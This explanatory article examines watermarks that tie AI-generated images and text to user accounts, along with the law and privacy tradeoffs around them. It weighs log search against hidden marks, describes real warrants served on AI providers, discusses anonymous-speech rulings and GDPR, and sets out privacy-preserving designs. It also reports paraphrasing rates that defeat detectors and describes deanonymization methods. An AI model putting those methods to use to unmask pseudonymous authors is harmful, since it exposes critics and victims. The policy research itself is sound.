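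| Google | SynthID payload of up to 136 bits, contents in use unknown | No public evidence that it does | The public can check for a mark through Gemini, but not read the payload | Not known |
| EU, Article 50 | None. Only a machine-readable sign of AI origin | Not required | Selected organizations get access to text detectors under the code | No period in Article 50. The GDPR limits storage of personal data |
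| California | Unique identifier in images, video and audio | Not required, but not forbidden | Public detector, which must hide personal provenance data | Detector uploads only as long as necessary. No limit on account tables |
| China | Content number in the metadata | Probably, through the provider's logs and identity checks | Anyone with the intact file. Platforms have to check for it | At least six months for logs on content without a visible label |
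| India | Unique identifier for the system that made the content | Not by itself | The rules don't specify | Registration details for 180 days after the account closes |

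## What does a mark add to the records providers already keep?

A provider that stores prompts and outputs can often trace content without any mark. If police are investigating a threatening letter, they can send the text to the provider, which can search its records for the same wording and see which account received it. Aremu and colleagues address the objection that an attribution mark therefore merely duplicates records many providers already have.

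### Searching stored outputs

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of search as a way to recognize reworded AI text. The provider saves every output. When someone submits a text, software finds the most similar stored output and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold.

The better of the two search methods they tried, BM25, is a standard search-engine formula. It ranks stored outputs by the words they share with the submitted text and gives rare words more weight. The software then scores the top result:

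score = 2 × shared words / (words in submitted text + words in stored output)

If a 300-word letter shares 217 words with a stored output of 320 words, it scores 0.7. An exact copy scores 1.

Paraphrasing damages a watermark more than it hinders this search, because a paraphrase keeps most names and much of the subject matter. In one experiment, heavy paraphrasing cut the green-list watermark's detection rate from 100% to 55.8%. The search still found 97.8% of the same texts among 3,000 stored outputs, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 15 million stored outputs, it found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in a collection based on old books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia.

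Those tests measured whether software could tell AI text from human text, not whether it found the right user. Thousands of students may ask for a summary of *Hamlet* and get similar answers, so the closest match to a reworded summary could easily belong to someone else. Krishna and colleagues consider a false-positive rate of 1% probably too high in practice, even though they were not proposing to accuse anyone. A long passage copied word for word is much safer evidence than a reworded one.

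Repeated paraphrasing weakens the search too. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds can reduce detection by 75%, although it is unclear whether the texts kept their meaning. Later researchers have used similar searches for other purposes. The detector in *FAID* (2025), for instance, searches its stored examples to recognize text from unfamiliar AI models, not to find accounts.

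### What the search costs and what it misses

Text takes up little storage space. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT produced about a trillion tokens a month, which would take up five terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. They calculated that searching a month of outputs would take 130 seconds on a laptop. If the volume were a hundred times larger, a thousand such computers could search it in 13 seconds. Pictures and video need far more space, but a provider could store a compact fingerprint of each one instead.

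A large archive also attracts demands unrelated to tracing. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The newspapers wanted to see how people used ChatGPT to create outputs that allegedly infringe the newspapers' copyrights.

The search can find only what the provider generated and kept. It misses text from other companies' models and from open models that people run themselves. It also works poorly on short texts. Krishna and colleagues' software found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens to search with, and needed about 50 to work well. Famous texts cause false matches. If a chatbot has reproduced the Gettysburg Address for one user, anyone else's post of the speech will match that user's conversation.

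Deletion also leaves gaps in a provider's records. If a provider deletes outputs after 30 days, it will have no record of a letter that turns up two months after it was generated. European users can ask a company to delete their data under the GDPR. Krishna and colleagues argue that companies may temporarily refuse such requests in order to detect AI text, but this is their own reading of the law.

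### What a mark can do that a search cannot

Aremu and colleagues reply that logs stay with the provider and cover only requests to its service, whereas a mark stays in the content wherever someone publishes it. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the provider can also search its logs for a letter found elsewhere if someone sends it a copy. Its marks, like its logs, cover only content from its own systems.

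A mark lets people outside the provider do part of the tracing, as they already can with the SynthID check that Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes. If a detector could also read a number linked to an account, a woman who found a fake nude of herself could report that number without sending the picture to the company that generated it. A police force with its own detector could sort hundreds of files by account before asking the provider for a name.

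A mark can also work when the provider never stored the content. Microsoft, for example, doesn't keep Paint's pictures, but it could still use the hidden GUID to trace a picture to a request if it has kept a record linking the two. A record with a request identifier, an account number and a time fits in about 32 bytes, so two billion requests would need 64 gigabytes, about one-eightieth of the space Krishna and colleagues estimated for the text itself. The record doesn't have to include anything the user wrote.

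Stored outputs are still useful alongside a mark because they can help expose a forgery. Krishna and colleagues mention proving innocence in a lawsuit as one reason for a provider to keep outputs.

### When many people receive the same thing

Marks are most useful when many people have received the same content, because a log alone then leaves a long list of suspects. Film distributors, for example, know which cinemas received a film, but not which copy a pirate recorded. In 1982 Kodak and the American film industry's trade association developed a code of tiny dots for several frames of each print. The dots in a pirated copy can identify the cinemas that showed that print, but not the audience member who recorded it. A later system for digital cinema, CineFence, hides 35 bits in every five minutes of film, enough for 34 billion different numbers.

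A mark can identify a person more reliably when the sender knows who received each copy. In 2004 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences expelled the actor Carmine Caridi after investigators traced pirated films to marked tapes that studios had sent him for awards voting. The studios did not have to rely on a name a customer had typed into a registration form, because they knew who had received each tape.

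Some online services mark screenshots in a similar way. Kotaku reported that the game *World of Warcraft* hid an account ID, the server name and the time in screenshots taken with its built-in function. Blizzard, the game's publisher, could in theory have used this information to find players who broke its rules or leaked confidential material. Blizzard did not answer Kotaku's questions, and it is unknown whether the company ever traced anyone this way.

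Douban, a Chinese social network, puts a user ID, a post ID and the time into screenshots. According to kay-a11y's *Hidden watermark*, a simple image filter made these details readable in 2022, but Douban has since encrypted them. If a thousand people read a post and one leaks a screenshot, the mark can narrow the thousand suspects in Douban's access log to one. No outcomes are known in this case either. Individually marked copies could have narrowed the search in the same way in the Reality Winner case, where the NSA's records left six suspects.

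A stored copy of an AI output tends to lead to a single account even without a mark, because two people who ask for the same picture usually get different ones. A log search could return many accounts for a standard definition or a few lines of routine code, since users who ask for these receive nearly identical answers. But a mark would not help much in those cases, because text that predictable has hardly any room for an account number.

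### If the provider deletes the account table

Without the account table, police could not trace an anonymous picture to a name. The provider could still say that its system made the picture, and police who already had a suspect could look for the same marked file on the suspect's computer. If the provider used fixed account numbers, police could also generate a new picture from the suspect's account and compare the marks, much as they can print a test page on a suspect's printer.

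A mark can therefore replace an archive of outputs, but not the records of who used the service. Its value depends on how long the provider keeps each. A provider that deletes both after 30 days gains almost nothing from marking. One that deletes outputs after 30 days but keeps user records for two years gains about 23 months in which an output can be traced to its user only through the mark.

### Investigations that used AI providers' records

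In 2025, Homeland Security Investigations, an American federal agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several child-abuse sites on the dark web. It obtained a federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data, which *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) calls the first known warrant of this kind.

The administrator had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some of his prompts and the answers. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. He also pasted part of a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A." Pfefferkorn (2025) explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the warrant covered names, addresses, payment data and other conversations from whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two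 long, distinctive responses. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public.

The request worked like the log search described above, with the pasted text as the query. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI finds such an account or how far back it can look. Pfefferkorn worries about broader warrants, because a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably list everyone who typed that prompt. A warrant based on an account payload would normally concern only one account.

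According to heise's *Precedent*, the agency did not need OpenAI's data to identify the man in the end, although the article's headline says the opposite. He had mentioned in the undercover chats that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* adds that he had described being too overweight to join the military, and that recruiters confirmed matching details about an applicant. It also reports that the government did not ask OpenAI for identifying information, which conflicts with Pfefferkorn's account of the warrant.

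In another case, the FBI obtained a warrant in January 2026 for a man's conversations with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that he is accused of harassing a couple, and that the FBI received the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that the FBI already knew who the suspect was and could specify his account. The records were evidence of what he had done and weren't needed to identify him.

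A Singapore court sentenced a landscaper to five weeks in prison after he used Google's Gemini to fake a photograph of a crocodile at a reservoir, which set off a search. Phone screenshots exposed him, according to IBTimes UK's *Landscaper Used Gemini AI Twice to Fool Boss With Fake Crocodile Photo* (2026). When prosecutors charged him, they alleged that he had deleted the pictures and an AI app's history from his phone, according to CNA's *Man charged over AI-generated image of crocodile that led to search operations* (2026).

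There appears to be no public case of a hidden mark identifying the person who made AI-generated content. The best-known success for such a mark came in July 2026, when a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes how the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID mark in the picture. The mark had survived screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, and it showed that the picture was AI-generated but not who made it. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that marks identifying accounts don't work, since few AI products are known to carry anything like them and police do not always reveal their methods.

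Government requests for ordinary records are growing quickly. OpenAI received 71 requests for user data in the second half of 2024. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, about eleven times as many in total. These totals do not show how many requests came from investigators who were still looking for a suspect.

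### Four kinds of misuse

**Intimate deepfakes.** A mark would have added little in the Grok case, because the FBI already had a suspect and could get his prompts. It could help more if a student anonymously posted a fake nude of a classmate. If the student had used a personal account, an intact mark would make them easy to find, even if the provider had not stored the picture. If they had used an app built on an unmarked open model, the picture would have no mark, and there might be no account records either.

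**Fraud.** A mark in a cloned voice is useful only if someone records the call. Professional fraudsters can register under false names or use stolen accounts. If the account was stolen, the mark would lead to its owner, who is another victim, and investigators would need login records to show that the requests came from someone else's device. Marks could still show that one account had produced the cloned voices used in fifty frauds, which would help the provider shut down the account even if nobody learned the fraudster's name.

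In the McConnell case, knowing that the political picture was fake was enough to correct the record. Knowing the maker's account would have helped identify who was behind the picture, but it would not have stopped the people who had already shared it. A foreign intelligence service could avoid being traced by running a model that doesn't mark its output.

Mistakes are especially damaging in politics. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found that Google's detector had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. SynthID also marks images edited with Google's AI, so an account mark in a political picture could identify someone who only retouched a real photograph.

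**Leaked documents.** A photograph of a genuine memo carries no AI attribution mark unless AI helped produce the memo or the photograph. But if an employee asks a chatbot to reword the memo before leaking it, to hide phrases that might identify the source, the chatbot could add a mark that leads to the employee's account. An employer could also use AI to give every employee a slightly different version of the memo, as studios do with marked films. The employer would know who received each version, so false registration would not be a problem, though a colleague could still have copied and leaked someone else's version.

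### Would a known mark deter anyone?

A mark can deter only people who know about it, and most Paint users have probably never heard of the GUID. Publicizing a mark might discourage some of them, but it would also tell the rest what to remove.

The court cases suggest that some offenders give little thought to providers' records. The dark-web administrator ran his sites on Tor, a network that hides where people connect from, yet he pasted his ChatGPT conversations into a chat with a stranger. If he did not worry about a record he could see in his own chat history, a hidden mark would probably not have stopped him. But court cases are poor evidence about deterrence, because they leave out anyone who decided not to make a fake.

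A provider could measure the effect of account marks on abuse by announcing them in some countries before others and comparing reports. It would also have to look for the same abuse outside its own service, since offenders who switched to an unmarked model would disappear from its figures.

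## What does traceability do to privacy and anonymous speech?

A mark that discourages a harasser can also discourage someone who wants to criticize an employer or a government anonymously. Researchers have demonstrated one of the privacy risks in small tests. Others have already occurred with metadata, account records and contact-tracing data, but are still hypothetical for attribution marks.

### Recognizing an account without its key

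In a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026, Aremu and colleagues argue that people should treat watermarks as a tool for monitoring as well as for labeling. They distinguish internal observers from external ones. An internal observer, such as the provider or a police force that the provider has given access, can use the detectors and knows which key belongs to which account. An external observer has no such access and can only collect what people publish.

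The internal observer correctly attributed at least 96% of outputs among 16 simulated accounts with separate keys, under all twelve methods. For the external observer, the researchers trained ordinary classification software on outputs whose accounts were known. They tested one text method, the green-list rule, and one image method, Tree-Ring, which shapes an image generator's starting noise. With 4,000 training examples per account (64,000 in all), the software picked the right account for 73.0% of new texts and 91.0% of new images, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. For texts, the right account was among the software's top three guesses 90.0% of the time.

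Every account answered the same prompts, and the test used prompts the software had not seen, so that the software could not identify accounts by what they wrote about. The researchers also ran two controls, one with the watermark turned off and one with the same key for every account. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing in both, so the software must have been identifying accounts by the differences between their keys.

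This shows that strangers can link a pseudonymous author's works through a watermark, but only under favorable conditions. Few individuals publish 4,000 AI texts under their own name, and a real provider has far more than 16 accounts. The green lists depended only on the previous token, which probably makes them easier to learn. The Tree-Ring accounts differed in the size and shape of their patterns as well as in a secret number, so the 91.0% may not apply to a provider that changes only the number. Aremu and colleagues also didn't test edited pictures or paraphrased texts.

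They then looked for a single target among the 16 accounts. The software identified all 100 of the target's texts but also attributed 48 of the other accounts' 1,500 texts to the target, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. That error rate would be dangerous in a wide search, because if the target had written one in every thousand texts checked, about 32 of every 33 matches would be wrong.

Some newer watermarks aim to make marked text indistinguishable from unmarked text for anyone without the key. Aremu and colleagues expect these watermarks to hinder outsiders but haven't tested this. The watermarks would make no difference to an observer who has the detectors.

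### Would the author be found anyway?

Pseudonymous authors often reveal who they are through what they write, even without a watermark. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the author. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

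The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The agent appears to have identified nine of the scientists, although the researchers could check the matches only by hand.

People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide, so a careful author would be harder to find. In a more difficult test, software had to match Reddit users across different movie communities. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, it found only 2.8% of the matches.

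The software in these tests used both writing style and facts such as employers, locations and careers. Other researchers concentrate on style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a method that measures stylistic features of two texts and uses a language model to judge from the results whether the same person wrote both.

A mark therefore adds little risk for a blogger who has published hundreds of posts about her job. It adds much more for somebody who publishes one picture or a short leaflet. It also adds much more for an author who is careful to omit personal details, such as the name of her town, because she can't leave out a mark that she doesn't know about.

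### Names in metadata and numbers in pixels

Metadata has exposed people in hiding. In December 2012 the magazine *Vice* published a photograph of the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was hiding from the Belizean police. GPS coordinates left in the file showed that he was in Guatemala, where police arrested him within days.

Content Credentials can add a name to such a file. In July 2026 WITNESS, a human-rights organization that helps people document abuses on video, published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The report describes seven scenarios in which credentials endanger people, and about thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026).

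Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes several examples. In one, a documentary filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs her editing software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organize and sends the clip anonymously to a press-freedom group, but the file still contains her name.

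In another scenario, an organization removes its name from footage of war crimes, but the credentials still show which tool signed the file. The organization has used the same tool for public videos under its own name, and few others in the region use it. A government can therefore match the files and work out who was filming, which can endanger people even without an account number.

WITNESS also warns that checking credentials can compromise the viewer's privacy. Depending on the software, checking a file may send a request to an outside server, which can record the viewer's network address, the time and the file. A government could use such records to find out who had looked at a banned video.

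All of these are fears rather than reported incidents, and WITNESS supports content credentials if they come with safeguards. WITNESS's *Potentially systematic provenance and authenticity infrastructure* (2022) describes the organization's role as co-chair of the task force on threats and harms at C2PA, the industry group.

The World Privacy Forum, a research group, reached similar conclusions in its 2025 review. Early versions of the C2PA standard could identify people directly. The drafters removed this capability in January 2024. A month later, a separate group began work on an extension for attaching verified identities, which can come from a driver's license or a social-media account. A company can still build the standard and the extension into one product, as the filmmaker's software does.

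C2PA's main reply is that people should have a choice. It advises developers to get clear consent before their tools start collecting data, and its standard lets users remove some details, such as a location. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a related group that Adobe funds, describes naming the creator as "entirely optional" on its *Frequently-asked questions* page.

The World Privacy Forum found limits to these protections. Users can't remove the record of how they edited a file, and the credentials show that something has been removed. An older copy of the credentials may also survive in a repository, where others can look it up. Audiences may trust a person's work less if she avoids credentials altogether.

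C2PA can't force developers or governments to follow its advice. Leonard Rosenthol, who chairs its technical working group, told the World Privacy Forum that anyone can mandate particular uses of the standard, though C2PA advises against writing such details into policy. In its own analysis, C2PA warns that governments could issue signing certificates to all citizens and use them to persecute journalists. Its *Initial Adoption Assessment* rates the use of C2PA data to expand surveillance and infer criminal intent "high" on four of five measures.

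A name in metadata and a number hidden in pixels call for different precautions. The filmmaker could have inspected and deleted the credentials, or the press-freedom group could have stripped them when the clip arrived, but neither step would remove a number from the pixels. Anyone who opens her file can read a name in its metadata, while tracing a number in the pixels to her requires the account table. The pixels would contain that number only if she had used AI.

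### Access that outlasts its purpose

Suppose a provider gives police a detector and its account table for a fraud investigation. If the police keep both and the keys don't change, they can later trace a political cartoon without asking the provider again. Aremu and colleagues point out that a single authorized search may be reasonable, and that the harm comes from repeated searches. Their tests show that detectors could support this kind of monitoring, but the researchers don't report anyone doing it.

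Governments have reused other sensitive records this way. Singapore told people it would use data from its TraceTogether program only to trace contacts of people with COVID-19. In January 2021 it acknowledged that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

Governments already routinely compel AI companies to disclose ordinary records, but no known case involves an attribution mark. A mark would change what a government needs to make such a request. The American agents who sought a ChatGPT user's data had prompts and answers that he had pasted into a chat. With a mark, they could have started from any marked picture he had posted. A government that jails its critics could likewise start from a marked cartoon of its president.

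Jiang and colleagues, who designed one of the attribution systems, accept that tracing conflicts with privacy but note that it doesn't require revealing users' identities to arbitrary third parties. Withholding identities protects users from curious strangers, but not from a court order or someone who steals the records.

Nobody is known to have stolen a table linking watermarks to accounts, but attackers have obtained similar data. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, and taken information about some of its API customers, including names, email addresses and user IDs. OpenAI says its watermarks contain no user details, so the stolen data couldn't be used to trace pictures. If the marks had contained those user IDs, the attacker could have matched pictures already online to names, and customers couldn't have changed the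 marks in copies that other people had saved.

A provider could also use marks to tell other companies how risky it considers a customer. *Account Risk-Based Watermarking of Generative AI Content* (Chen, Ya and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each account a risk score based on its behavior. One watermark would show that AI had made a picture, and a second would carry risk information based on the score and the prompt. Social networks could read this information and add a warning or let users filter the picture out.

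This is a published proposal, and there is no evidence that anyone uses it. Such a mark wouldn't have to identify Alice, and it would need only a few bits, so it could fit in a fairly short text. But if the provider misjudged her because she writes crime novels, the mistake would affect her work on every platform that read the mark, and she might never learn why fewer people saw her work.

### The right to an anonymous leaflet

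American law protects anonymous authors from some of these harms. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that required handbills to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for them. Manuel Talley had distributed handbills calling for a boycott of stores that sold goods from companies that discriminated in hiring. The city argued that it needed the names to find people responsible for fraud and libel, but the law covered every handbill, however harmless. Mandatory account marks would have the same weakness, because they would also apply to harmless content.

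In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers." The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that the choice to remain anonymous is part of free speech, and that Ohio could use its existing laws against fraud and libel. It left open whether a narrower identification rule might be acceptable.

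A hidden number is less intrusive than a printed name because readers can't see who the author is. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999). It rejected a Colorado rule that made people collecting signatures for ballot measures wear name badges. It looked more favorably on requiring them to file a signed statement with their names and addresses, since this didn't expose them to hostile strangers while they were speaking. A state could use the same reasoning to defend a mandatory identifier. Opponents could reply that Colorado's filing covered one regulated activity, while an identifier in AI output could cover satire, private letters and everything else people make with AI.

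These cases restrict governments, not private companies. The First Amendment doesn't stop Microsoft from numbering its customers' pictures or Xerox from adding dots to printed pages. A law that requires identifiers, or a threat from officials, is easier to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. If a company cooperates willingly, its customers have much weaker grounds for a challenge.

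Courts can also protect anonymous speakers when someone asks for their names. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out a test that many other courts have followed in some form. The person suing must try to notify the anonymous author, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the author's right to anonymity. The test protects Alice if a company asks a court to unmask her, but not if a stranger links her works by comparing the hidden marks in them.

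### When a number counts as personal data

European data-protection law applies to private companies as well as governments. Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified by means that people are reasonably likely to use. A random request identifier can be personal data, but not necessarily for everyone who has it.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued Germany because federal websites stored their visitors' network addresses. The websites couldn't identify visitors on their own, but the visitors' internet providers could. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the addresses were personal data for a website operator if the operator had legal means to identify a visitor with the provider's help. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court confirmed that pseudonymized data can be personal for one organization and not for another.

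Applied to marks, those rulings suggest these answers:

| Who has the identifier? | Is it likely to be personal data for them? |
|---|---|
| A provider that keeps the account table | Yes |
| A provider that has deleted the table | No, unless its prompts or other logs still point to the user |
| A newspaper that reads the number in an anonymous picture | Usually not, unless it has a realistic legal way to learn the name |
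| A data broker that finds the same account number in Alice's signed work | Probably yes |

The GDPR doesn't ban attribution marks. A provider may be able to justify them if its interest in preventing abuse outweighs the effect on users. That argument is stronger for a service that makes realistic pictures of people than for one that corrects spelling.

### Do people hold back when they feel watched?

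Researchers have found signs that surveillance makes people more cautious, though apparently nobody has tested this with attribution marks. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Their combined monthly views had risen to about 3.0 million before June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of the NSA's internet surveillance, and fell to about 2.2 million within two months. Changes in the news could explain some of the drop, but Penney didn't find the same sudden fall in comparison groups of less sensitive articles.

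Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. They compared searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the same revelations. Afterward, people searched less for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

In a 2016 experiment with 255 participants, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them about government monitoring, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder made some people less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them, especially people who considered the monitoring justified. She did not measure what participants actually posted.

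Those studies concern surveillance by a government, and people may react differently to a number that a software company controls. South Korea offers a closer comparison. In 2007, it began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Users could still post under a pseudonym, so the website knew who they were but readers didn't. According to a widely cited government figure, the share of malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the first year.

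The policy also created large stores of identity data. In 2011 hackers stole information on about 35 million users of two South Korean sites, Nate and Cyworld. The next year the country's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the policy, finding that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts and that it discouraged lawful speech.

A provider could announce its marks in some countries before others to see whether they deter abuse. It could also compare how much political satire people make in the two groups. If fake nudes became rarer but satire didn't, the fear that marks cause self-censorship would look exaggerated.

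### What anonymity costs victims

Anonymity can also silence people. In a 2020 survey of 901 journalists in 125 countries by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, 73% of the women said they had experienced online violence in their work, and 30% said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media. A reporter who stops publishing after someone circulates fake nudes of her has lost some of her freedom of speech, and finding the person responsible might help restore it. Justice Antonin Scalia argued more broadly in his *McIntyre* dissent that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier by removing accountability.

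European human-rights law recognizes the victim's interest. In 1999 somebody placed a sexual advertisement on a Finnish dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with a link to his picture. A man contacted the boy and suggested meeting. Police asked the internet provider to identify the person who had placed the advertisement. The provider refused, and the courts found that Finnish law didn't allow them to order disclosure for that type of offense.

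In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had violated a boy's right to respect for his private life because it lacked a way to identify the offender and bring him to justice. The provider already had the relevant records, so a hidden mark would not have been necessary. A mark could matter today if the boy's picture were an AI fake passed along through several anonymous accounts. The court said that users' confidentiality must sometimes yield to preventing crime and protecting other people's rights, and that lawmakers have to provide a way to reconcile these interests. It did not say that websites must identify everyone.

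## Can harmful users be traced while others stay anonymous?

Only in part, because a provider has to mark a picture before anyone knows whether it will do harm. Whoever can trace a harasser's pictures can therefore usually trace Alice's too. But the provider can limit who has that power, how long it lasts and how many people must agree to use it. The simplest designs do this through keys and records:

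| Design | Who can identify Alice | What has to happen first | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for everyone | Nobody, from the mark alone | Does not apply | Any link from the content to an account |
| Keys shared by groups | The provider, with other evidence | Somebody reads the group number and narrows down the members | A direct answer |
| Keys changed over time | The provider, or anyone with its key records | Somebody tests the content against the keys in use when she made it | Old content, if the provider destroys old keys |
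| Request identifiers with early deletion | The provider, until it deletes the account table | Somebody looks up the identifier | Cases that surface after the deletion |
| Restricted detectors | Anyone with a suitable detector and the account table | The provider authorizes checks on that kind of content | Checks outside the permitted scope |

Aremu and colleagues recommend group keys, key changes and restricted access in their position paper, but they haven't tested any of them.

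### One key for everyone

Neither a hacker nor a court can identify an account from a watermark that uses a single shared key, as Anthropic's text watermark appears to. Investigators would have to search stored outputs instead.

A shared key still lets anyone with the detector learn that Alice used AI for a particular letter. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, limit even that. Their watermark obeys this rule for every key and every text:

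e^(−ε) × p ≤ q ≤ e^ε × p

Here, p is the probability that the unmarked model generates the text, q is the probability that the marked model generates it, and ε is a privacy setting, with smaller values giving more privacy.

The software uses the key to sort whole answers, not single words, into green and red. It delivers every green answer to the user. It delivers a red answer with probability e^(−ε), and otherwise the model writes another. When ε is 1, the software delivers 37% of red answers, and the model writes about 1.5 answers for each one delivered.

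If half of all unmarked answers are green, about 73% of marked ones will be. One green letter is therefore weak evidence that Alice used the model, because it raises the odds by only 46%. A university that found 600 green essays among 1,000 could still estimate that about 43% came from the model, since (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50) ≈ 0.43. In Han and Hashimoto's tests on web text, the typical error at this setting was about four percentage points.

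The limit applies to each text separately, so it protects Alice less if she writes a lot. In a test with 100 essays and a weaker privacy setting, the typical error was about 11 points. Someone with the key and 100 of Alice's essays could use the same arithmetic to estimate how often she uses the model.

### Hiding in a group

A provider with a billion accounts could keep some ability to trace users by putting the accounts into random groups of 1,000 and marking content with the group's number. That makes a million groups, so the mark needs about 20 bits instead of 30. The shorter mark helps most with text, which has the least room for hidden data. One mark narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, so an investigator needs other evidence, such as login times or a city, to identify the user.

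A group of 1,000 hides Alice much less well from people who know her. Suppose her employer believes that one of its 200 workers made an anonymous cartoon, and can read the group number in it. If the same number appears in a picture that Alice signed, the match practically identifies her, because the expected number of colleagues who share her group is only about 0.0002 (199 divided by a million). The provider could put all 200 workers in one group, but the number would then reveal where they work.

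Reshuffling the groups every month would stop the employer from matching a new cartoon to an old picture. But it would make Alice easier to find for anyone who has the membership lists. Suppose she posts one cartoon in January and another in February under the same pseudonym, so that both clearly have the same author. Each of the 999 other accounts in her January group has about a one in a million chance of joining her again in February. The expected number of other accounts in both groups is:

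999 × 999 / 999,999,999 ≈ 0.001

Two pictures are therefore almost always enough to single out Alice. Larger groups only raise the number of pictures needed. With a million accounts in each group, two pictures leave about 1,000 other accounts on average, three leave about one, and four leave about 0.001.

Fixed groups avoid the problem because every picture Alice makes leads to the same 1,000 accounts. However, anyone who can read the marks can connect all of her work to that group for as long as she keeps the account.

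### Changing keys and deleting records

Changing each account's key every month makes it harder for a stranger to learn Alice's pattern, because few people publish the thousands of examples a stranger would need in a month. It doesn't protect against anyone who has the record of old and new keys, or against a provider that calculates all its keys from one master secret and can therefore recalculate the old ones. A safer method is to compute each month's key from the previous one with a function that nobody can reverse, then destroy the previous key. Neither a thief who copies today's key nor the police can then work backward to Alice's older pictures, although the thief can work forward to next month's key.

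Deleting the account table early has a similar effect. If each picture carries a new request identifier and the provider deletes the table after 30 days, a hacker who breaks in later finds only recent customers. But a dishonest employee could have copied the table before it was deleted, and a government could order the company to stop deleting it. Outsiders can't reliably check that every backup is gone. Early deletion also hurts victims, since a woman who discovers a fake nude of herself six months after it was made can't use the mark to learn who made it.

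### Restricting detectors

A provider can also give an investigator a detector that works on only some content. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) built a prototype, described in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*. Software labels each output, for example by subject, and combines the label with the provider's master key to calculate the secret used for the watermark. A detection key can reproduce that secret only for permitted labels, so a detector limited to finance would not find the watermark in a political essay.

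Huang and colleagues designed the method to detect AI content, so a provider would have to adapt it to identify accounts. The method also depends on how content is labelled, since a cartoon about a corrupt bank might be labelled as finance, which would let the fraud police check it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent misuse within the permitted subject. A state that seizes the master key can also check everything. *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024) instead limits detection to a chosen set of people, each with their own key.

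If the provider runs the detector, it can see the text that somebody is checking, even when the detector is restricted. *VOW* avoids this by scrambling the text first. For example, a newsroom's software scrambles each word and its context before sending them to the provider. The provider applies its secret key to the scrambled data and proves that it used the key it had committed to publicly. The newsroom's software then unscrambles the results and runs the statistical test itself.

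The proof prevents the provider from passing off a false detection result, though the provider can still refuse to answer. In tests, the detector found the mark in 99.4% of 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. However, anyone who has the watermarking key can create a new text that passes, so the proof doesn't prevent a provider from planting the mark.

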